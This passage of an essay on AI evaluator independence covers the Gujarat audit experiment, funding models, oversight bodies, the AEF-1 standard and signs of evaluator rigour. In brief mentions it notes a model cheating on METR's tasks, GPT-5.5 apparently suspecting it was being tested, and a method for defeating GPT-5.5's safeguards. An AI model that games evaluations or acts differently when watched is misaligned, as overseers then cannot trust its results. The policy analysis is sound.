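4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

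Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants in the comparison group, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator the results. Duflo and colleagues could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

The false reports were easiest to see for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants that hired their own auditors, 73 per cent of the reported readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19 per cent of the repeat measurements fell in that range. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the limit, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were.

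| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors reported as just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| How far auditors under-reported pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The scheme therefore removed most but not all of the false reporting. Its success didn't depend on attracting more honest auditors, because firms working under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the scheme. These firms included 15 of the 34 active in the second year.

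About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants in the scheme was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed a good deal to this estimate, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was slightly over. Honest reports therefore changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

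### Which change made the difference?

The experiment compares plants that got the whole package with plants that got none of it, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Testing every combination of the four changes would have required 16 groups, and with only about 30 plants in each, the results would not have been reliable.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would fail on their own. If auditors were paid from a central fund but plants still chose them, plants could keep looking for a lenient one. If colleges repeated the measurements but plants still hired the auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get its next job. An assigned auditor whose work nobody checked could take a bribe, or keep the fee and invent the readings.

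The first of these arguments applies to evaluators that refuse fees, such as METR. The experiment changed choice and payment together, so it is not evidence that removing payment alone is enough.

The bonus for accuracy was the only part of the scheme that started separately from the rest. Reported pollution at plants in the scheme fell during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonus began. The comparison group had no similar jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers had also just shown auditors how accurate their first-year readings were and drawn new assignments, so the bonus may not explain the whole jump.

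Under random assignment, an auditor can't win work through a reputation for either leniency or accuracy. Losing the reward for accuracy matters, because Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat's old market. A scheme with random assignment needs some other reward for good work, such as the bonus or a larger share of future assignments.

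### Who else could pay AI evaluators?

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that make evaluators less dependent on developers. They list several models but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well the models work.

| Who pays | How the money reaches the evaluator | Whom the evaluator must please |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Developers pay premiums, and the insurer hires the evaluator | The insurer |
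| The industry | Every developer pays a levy into a fund, which hires evaluators | Whoever runs the fund |
| A regulator's pool | Developers pay the regulator, which assigns and pays evaluators | The regulator |
| Taxpayers | The government funds an institute that does the testing itself | Ministers |
| Philanthropists | Donors make grants to evaluators | Donors |
| Users of the reports | Businesses or investors buy the reports | Subscribers |

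Of these, only the regulator's pool necessarily takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Under the others, a developer could still refuse an evaluator unless a law required it to grant access.

Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate evaluations, because they lose money when an evaluator misses a danger. But this applies only to losses they have agreed to cover. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, and the policy pays out at most $500 million. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $500,000, so it wouldn't spend more than that each year to remove the danger. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, and note that some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI altogether. Developers could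 also shop for an insurer with undemanding evaluators, although that insurer would have to pay any claims that resulted.

Even a small levy could pay for many more evaluators. If developers had a combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, enough to employ 200 people at $500,000 each. No single developer could then cut off an evaluator's income. But developers share an interest in public confidence in AI, so if they controlled the fund, they might avoid hiring any evaluator that had embarrassed one of them. Independent trustees would reduce this risk, and a compulsory levy would stop a developer from withdrawing its money in retaliation.

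A regulator's pool is closest to the Gujarat scheme. The regulator needs accurate information, so an evaluator has less to gain from pleasing the developer. However, if the regulator has already allowed a company to release a model, a report that the model is dangerous will embarrass the regulator as well as the company, and an evaluator that wants more assignments may take this into account.

A government institute doesn't have to compete for assignments, but its government may be a large customer of the companies whose models the institute tests. Ministers who have just bought a model for the civil service or the armed forces may not want their own institute to publish its faults. Security agencies may want to keep a model's hacking ability secret so that they can use it.

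Donor-funded evaluators have to keep their donors interested. People who give because they fear AI may be more willing to fund an evaluator that finds alarming things, which could tempt evaluators to exaggerate. A donor whose fortune is in AI shares would prefer reassuring findings. Evaluators can limit both problems by raising money from donors who disagree with one another.

### Why users rarely pay

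Having the people who rely on the reports pay for them seems like the natural solution, since they want only accuracy. Evidence from credit ratings gives this some support. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

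Bongaerts (2014) modelled competition between the two kinds of agency and found that those paid by investors are generally not viable, because too many people benefit from their work without paying. They can thrive and counter inflated ratings only under very limited conditions.

This could happen to an AI evaluator. Suppose a careful evaluation costs $500,000, and 100 businesses would each gain $20,000 from knowing the result. The evaluation is worth $2 million in total, and the evaluator could cover its costs by selling the report to 50 of them for $10,000 each. But any business can see which model the subscribers choose and copy them. If 60 businesses do so, the other 40 pay only $400,000 and the evaluator loses money. It could cover its costs with 40 subscribers by raising the price to $12,500, but that would give each of them more reason to copy instead.

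A later model in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) adds that investors can't recover the rating fee, even if the rating persuades them not to buy the bond. In this model, investor-paid ratings are more accurate, but they leave investors who don't pay for the ratings with the worse bonds. They also reduce overall welfare because two agencies do the same work.

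The problem of leftovers doesn't apply well to AI, because a developer can sell the same model to any number of customers. The problem of people who benefit without paying is probably worse for AI. A dangerous model could harm people who have never used it, and they have no reason to subscribe to reports about it. Subscribers would mainly pay for tests of things that affect their own business, such as whether a model leaks customers' data.

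A user-paid evaluator could be useful even if it stayed small. Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019), in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that investors demanded higher interest from companies whose issuer-paid ratings were more favourable than their investor-paid ones. A second opinion can therefore make inflated approval less valuable. In AI, though, an evaluator working for users would normally have to wait until a model was on sale, because the developer would have little reason to give it earlier access.

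### Who checks the evaluators?

Whoever pays, someone has to check whether evaluators do careful work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator. This body would accredit AI evaluators under government-approved standards, inspect their work, and punish serious violations with fines or loss of accreditation. It could inspect an assessment by having another evaluator redo it with the same access. To keep governments or companies from capturing the body, they suggest that several governments appoint its board, that many board members come from outside both AI and auditing, and that its funding come from varied sources.

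Such a body would make an omission more likely to be discovered and more expensive. In the earlier example, an audit office stood to lose $10 million if it was caught omitting a weakness, so reporting the weakness became cheaper once the chance of exposure reached about 6%. If only inspectors could expose the omission, and they examined one audit in ten, they would have to catch it about 63% of the time when they looked to reach that threshold.

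Inspections seem to make financial auditors stricter. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect foreign auditors whose clients have shares listed in the United States, but some governments don't allow it. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients manipulated reported profits less. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, so inspections may not explain the whole gap.

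An overseer can also come under pressure. The SEC supervises the PCAOB and, under President Trump, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The PCAOB's reports published in August 2026 found serious deficiencies in only 8 per cent of the Big 4 audits it inspected in 2025, down from 20 per cent in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2023. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of the latest fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000.

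The firms may have improved, but the article suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement but has published nothing similar about this one. The article presents this as speculation, because audit firms can privately challenge the findings in a draft inspection report and the law keeps those exchanges secret, so the public can't see what, if anything, the regulator conceded.

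### Could the Gujarat scheme work for frontier AI?

The Gujarat scheme relied on a measure that everyone accepted. A second team could return to the same chimney and measure it with the same equipment, in the same units. A second team can also rerun an AI evaluator's tasks on the same model with the same harness, but the two teams may still disagree about what the results mean. For example, METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied greatly depending on how METR treated cheating. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI.

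Without an agreed measure of accuracy, a bonus meant to reward it can reward agreement instead. Suppose an evaluator earns extra if a second team reaches the same conclusion. The evaluator is 80% sure that it has found a real danger, but thinks the second team has only a 30% chance of noticing it. The evaluator would have a 30% chance of earning the bonus if it reported the danger and a 70% chance if it kept quiet.

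The second team could avoid this problem by checking the evidence for a reported danger instead of searching for the danger again. This would work best for findings that an evaluator can demonstrate. For example, another team with the same access could have tried the UK AI Security Institute's method for defeating GPT-5.5's safeguards and seen whether it worked. A report that found nothing is much harder to check. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman that might help, in which whoever employs an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An oversight body could plant a hidden fault in a test model and see which evaluators found it, though evaluators that catch planted faults might still miss natural ones.

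The small number of evaluators is another obstacle. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and the colleges that checked them never competed with them for plants' business. In AI, the people best able to repeat an evaluator's work are likely to be its rivals or friends. If a field of 300 people had to repeat one evaluation in five, it would need about 60 more people with the same skills.

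Developers would probably want a right to reject an assigned evaluator, since not every evaluator can keep an unreleased model secure. Even a limited right could defeat the purpose of assigning evaluators. If five evaluators were qualified and each developer could reject one without giving a reason, every developer might reject the strictest, leaving it with no work and giving the others a reason to avoid becoming the strictest. An oversight body could instead settle security questions when it accredits evaluators and allow later objections only for specific reasons.

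An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need a lot of time to learn about each client. But long assignments bring evaluators closer to the people they assess. Gujarat's auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, whereas Apollo's team spent four months examining OpenAI. Random assignment can stop a developer from choosing evaluators it is already friendly with, but it can't stop the two from becoming friendly during the assignment.

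Finally, someone must be able to force a developer to give its assigned evaluator access. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, or cut off its water and electricity, but about 30 per cent of the plants in each group still submitted none in a typical year. Some had closed or said the rules didn't apply to them, while others risked the penalties. An AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could leave a voluntary scheme, so random assignment would have to be required by law.

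## How could an outsider tell whom an evaluator serves?

Until a law stops developers from choosing their own evaluators, outsiders have to judge evaluators by what they publish. A lenient evaluator can also write a good independence policy, so a sign of rigour is useful only if it is harder for a lenient evaluator to produce than for a strict one.

Suppose a reputation for strictness brings an evaluator an extra $300,000 a year in donations. Drafting rules on staff shares costs any evaluator $20,000, so strict and lenient evaluators both publish rules, and readers can't use them to tell which is which. Publishing the number of assessments that developers ended early costs a strict evaluator $100,000, because one cautious developer stays away. It costs a lenient evaluator $500,000, because its clients chose it partly for the chance to leave quietly. Only the strict evaluator gains by publishing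 the number, so readers can infer that an evaluator that publishes it is strict.

Outsiders can look for nine signs in public documents. Nobody has measured what each would cost to fake, but a plausible ranking, from hardest to easiest, is:

1. The evaluator compares companies with one another.
2. It reports assessments that ended without publication.
3. It has published adverse findings about things that matter.
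4. It gets little or no income from developers.
5. It assesses some models without their developers' involvement.
6. It can publish without a developer's approval.
7. It publishes the terms of its access.
8. It discloses redactions.
9. It has rules on its staff's interests.

### Signs that could cost an evaluator its clients

An evaluator that compares its clients will find it hard to please all of them. It can tell four developers that their safeguards are adequate, but it can't rank all four first. If it protects one developer from last place, it has to put another there, and that developer knows its own systems well enough to dispute an unfair ranking.

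An evaluator may have an innocent reason to avoid comparisons. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors design their studies differently because the field lacks technical standards, which makes results hard to compare. Comparisons can also suggest differences that aren't there. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its likely score on similar questions ranges from 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scored 87 may be no better. An evaluator that wanted to please both clients and the public could publish only inconclusive comparisons, or rank last a company whose business it doesn't need.

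If evaluators disclosed abandoned assessments, outsiders could see how often developers leave when they dislike the findings. Some developers leave for harmless reasons, such as cancelling the model, so evaluators should also disclose who ended the work and whether the developer had already seen a draft. A lenient evaluator could still avoid having abandoned assessments to report by giving in to clients' demands over wording, so that none needed to leave. It could also call the early weeks an informal trial and count the assessment only once the results looked good.

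A record of adverse findings shows that an evaluator has risked losing business. But readers can learn little from the number of criticisms, because an evaluator can publish ten small ones and leave out a large one. For example, a report could look tough and still please the developer if it objected to the developer's survey questions, sample sizes and charts but didn't mention that the developer's monitoring had failed half its tests.

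Readers can check whether the evaluator addressed the claim that the developer's decision depends on. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building public assessments around developers' safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. If a developer had to publish the claim before testing began, the evaluator would find it harder to leave out its finding on that claim, though the developer could still choose an easy one.

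### Signs that cost money

An evaluator that takes no fees gives up income but may still want access, and free computing can make it dependent in a similar way. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) distinguishes between resources that an evaluator controls and those that a provider can withdraw. The paper treats philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control while they last, and credits from a provider as only partly under its control.

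An evaluator that gets a low share of its income from developers can still have other ties to them. It might get 5 per cent of its income from developers and 60 per cent from a donor whose fortune is in developers' stock. It could also move a developer's payments to a sister company, or describe them as product sales. An outsider can learn little about a government institute's rigour from this share, because taxpayers fund the institute whether it is strict or lenient.

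Uninvited assessments show that an evaluator can work without a developer's approval. The latest one on METR's list is from June 2025, and METR has done all four of its model evaluations since then in partnership with developers. An evaluator could fake independence by testing only companies that will never be its clients. An uninvited and unflattering report on a current client would be much better evidence of independence, though the report would probably have to be about a model already on sale.

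### Signs that are cheap to fake

The right to publish without approval protects an evaluator that wants to publish awkward findings. But it may be weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because a developer may grant it most readily to an evaluator that it trusts never to use it. In Frenkel's terms, a private reputation for leniency could earn an evaluator excellent publication rights. Occasions when an evaluator used the right against the developer's wishes are therefore better evidence than the right itself.

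Published access terms let readers judge how much the evaluator could see and who controlled the text. METR begins its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 by explaining that the agreement was unpaid, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Readers learn more from these details than from the word "independent". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* identifies control over the evaluator's notes and records as another term worth checking, because too much control by the developer could undermine the assessment.

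Contract terms can make an evaluator look more or less constrained than it is. OpenAI had a legal right to block parts of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR says OpenAI changed none of the report's conclusions. An evaluator could also have permissive written terms but an unspoken understanding that it won't embarrass anyone. Or it could publish its least restrictive contract and keep the others private.

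Disclosing redactions can make a lenient evaluator look more open than a strict one. Suppose each finds ten things a developer would like to hide. The strict evaluator puts all ten in its draft, the developer removes four, and the evaluator announces four redactions. The lenient evaluator omits six from its draft and can truthfully announce that the developer redacted nothing.

Readers can also misunderstand a statement that a report has no redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions on which the company wanted METR to comment. But it adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. Outsiders could therefore read Anthropic's full argument and still be unable to check it.

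Rules on staff conflicts of interest are the easiest sign for an evaluator to produce, because it can adopt strict ones without changing any of its reports. They are more informative if the evaluator also says how often it applied them, for example that it kept three people off a project because they owned shares. The rules can also make a careful evaluator look worse, because one that discloses a researcher's previous job at a developer may attract more criticism than one that never asks about past jobs.

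### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, has tried to standardise several of these disclosures. In December 2025 it published AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). According to Transluce's *Governance* page, AEF-1 is both a standard and a checklist, and Transluce founded and chairs the Forum.

As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises the standard, an independent evaluator needs:

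- enough access, which means at least the freedom to ask the model open-ended questions and ideally a view of its internal workings
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results

The standard also covers conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes conditions that the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts. The evaluator answers questions about conflicts in the checklist, such as whether anyone on the project also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

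The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists three early adopters of AEF-1. Transluce used it in an evaluation of how models behave on mental health, METR used it in its *Frontier Risk Report*, and SecureBio included it in its principles.

### What AEF-1 leaves out

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has examined the Forum's members and their funding, thinks AEF-1 makes captured evaluations look independent. His most concrete objection is that the employment question covers only people who work for a developer at the same time, so it misses those who have just left one, recently finished consulting for one, or are waiting for a job offer. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

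Bak-Coleman gives examples from published evaluations. One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No", which was accurate. A contributor to the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, had left OpenAI for METR, and the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention this move.

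His source for the job talks is a section of METR's report that discloses details of its process, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. Readers could then consider the conflict when they judged the report. An evaluator that wanted to please both clients and the public could give the same truthful "No" and disclose nothing more. That would arguably break the general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, but the evaluator would decide which conflicts were relevant.

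AEF-1 is also weak on competitors. Its condition on control would not stop a developer from having an evaluator it controlled assess a rival, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the developer held. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue assessing OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists' associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A member with ties to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

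Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' hope of future access and that donors' stakes in AI companies can stay undisclosed. Disclosure can't easily solve the first problem, because every evaluator that wants another invitation would have to disclose the same hope. Donors' stakes would be easier to disclose, at least for an evaluator's largest donors.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also questions who is setting the standard. It argues that many of the Forum's members share funders and people with one another and with the AI industry. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser at Transluce. Evaluators have an interest in a standard they can already meet. Still, these ties and gaps don't show that any evaluator softened a finding, and METR's assessment of Anthropic contained criticism that the company can't have welcomed.

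A more basic limit is that evaluators complete the checklist for one evaluation at a time, so even perfect answers about published evaluations can't reveal unpublished ones.

The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter, signed by more than 100 people, asks developers for more than AEF-1 does. Evaluators who work inside a company should have no other significant business with it. The company should let them say how their conclusions differ from those of its employees and of other evaluators. Any process for redacting a report should have a time limit and protect only certain interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The letter also calls for funding that continues even if an evaluator reaches unflattering conclusions. But its conditions don't mention assessments that a developer ends early.

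### What government institutes advise

After a discussion in the international network of government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recorded that what evaluators should share was still an open question. The network's Canadian member later proposed that evaluators should be as open as possible by default. At a minimum, it said, they should explain the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any potential conflicts of interest, including their relationship with the developer.

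The Canadian AI Safety Institute also explains what to withhold. Details of a successful attack could help criminals, and published test questions can end up in a model's training data. The institute therefore suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer, which needs to know about weaknesses to fix them.

In *Best Practice* (2026), a technical guide to automated tests, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record every change they make to a test as they refine it, along with the reason for the change and its effect on the results. Such a log could help expose an evaluator that stopped trying to draw out a model's abilities as soon as it got a reassuring score.

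Evaluators can follow the Canadian advice without saying whether the developer could approve or redact the report. For example, an evaluator could truthfully write "we worked in partnership with the developer" whether it kept full control of its text or let the developer rewrite it.

### The signs applied to three evaluators

METR relies on donations, Apollo Research on fees, and Epoch AI on both. Epoch mainly publishes data and test scores, so some signs of whom an evaluator serves mean something different for it.

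| Sign, hardest to fake first | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares companies | Avoided this in its *Frontier Risk Report* | Not covered in its published norms | Yes, by scoring rival models on the same problems |
| Reports abandoned assessments | Not public | Not covered in its published norms | Lists projects for clients, which would reveal some |
| Adverse findings | Called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate | Found signs that GPT-5.5 suspected it was being tested | Gives scores on FrontierMath, not verdicts on safety |
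| Income from developers | No fees, but free tokens | Charges market rates, with no share given in its norms | Some paid work, alongside large donations |
| Assessments without the developer | 3 of 15 model evaluations, all of Chinese models | Not covered in its published norms | Can score any company's model on FrontierMath |
| Right to publish without approval | Depends on the contract | In its OpenAI pilot, with limits on confidential material | For FrontierMath scores, but not for the questions |
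| Access terms | Described in its reports | Described for its OpenAI pilot | Explained for FrontierMath, after criticism |
| Redactions | Disclosed if important to its conclusions | May say when OpenAI won't confirm something | Now discloses the sponsor it first had to keep secret |
| Staff and financial interests | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Bars staff with a financial interest from that evaluation | Discloses that its reserves include AI shares |

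METR discloses a lot about its contracts and its disagreements with developers, but it does least on the two signs that are hardest to fake. Epoch does better on comparisons, partly because it can give every model the same mathematics problems. METR would have the harder task of weighing one company's monitoring against another's security.

Apollo Research sets every new project to its highest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify sharing more. That is sensible for research that could help someone misuse a model, but it means an outsider can't infer anything from Apollo's silence about a project.

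### The disclosure that would tell outsiders most

Honest comparisons would be the hardest sign to fake, but evaluators need common methods before they can make them fairly. They could publish a count of every assessment they begin, and how each one ended, without any new science. This would also make the other signs easier to interpret, because a record of adverse findings means little if nobody knows how many findings went unpublished.

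Suppose two evaluators have each published twelve reports, three of them adverse. The first began twelve assessments. The second began twenty, but developers ended eight of them after seeing a draft. Readers who see only the published reports would find adverse results in 25 per cent of cases for both. If they also knew how many assessments each evaluator began, they could work out that the second's true figure might be anywhere from 15 per cent, if all eight drafts were favourable, to 55 per cent, if all eight were adverse.

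An evaluator could publish a yearly statement such as "we began eleven assessments, published eight, are still working on two, and stopped one at the developer's request after sending a draft". Because there are so few developers, journalists might guess which one had withdrawn. To make this harder, the evaluator could delay the statement by six months or combine several years. It could also give the names in confidence to a government body.

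The count should include any project in which a developer gave the evaluator more access than ordinary customers get, so that evaluators can't relabel failed assessments as informal trials. Developers could publish matching lists of the evaluators they admitted and the assessments they ended. An evaluator could then hide an abandoned assessment only if the developer also left it out, and both would have to trust everyone who had worked on it to keep quiet.
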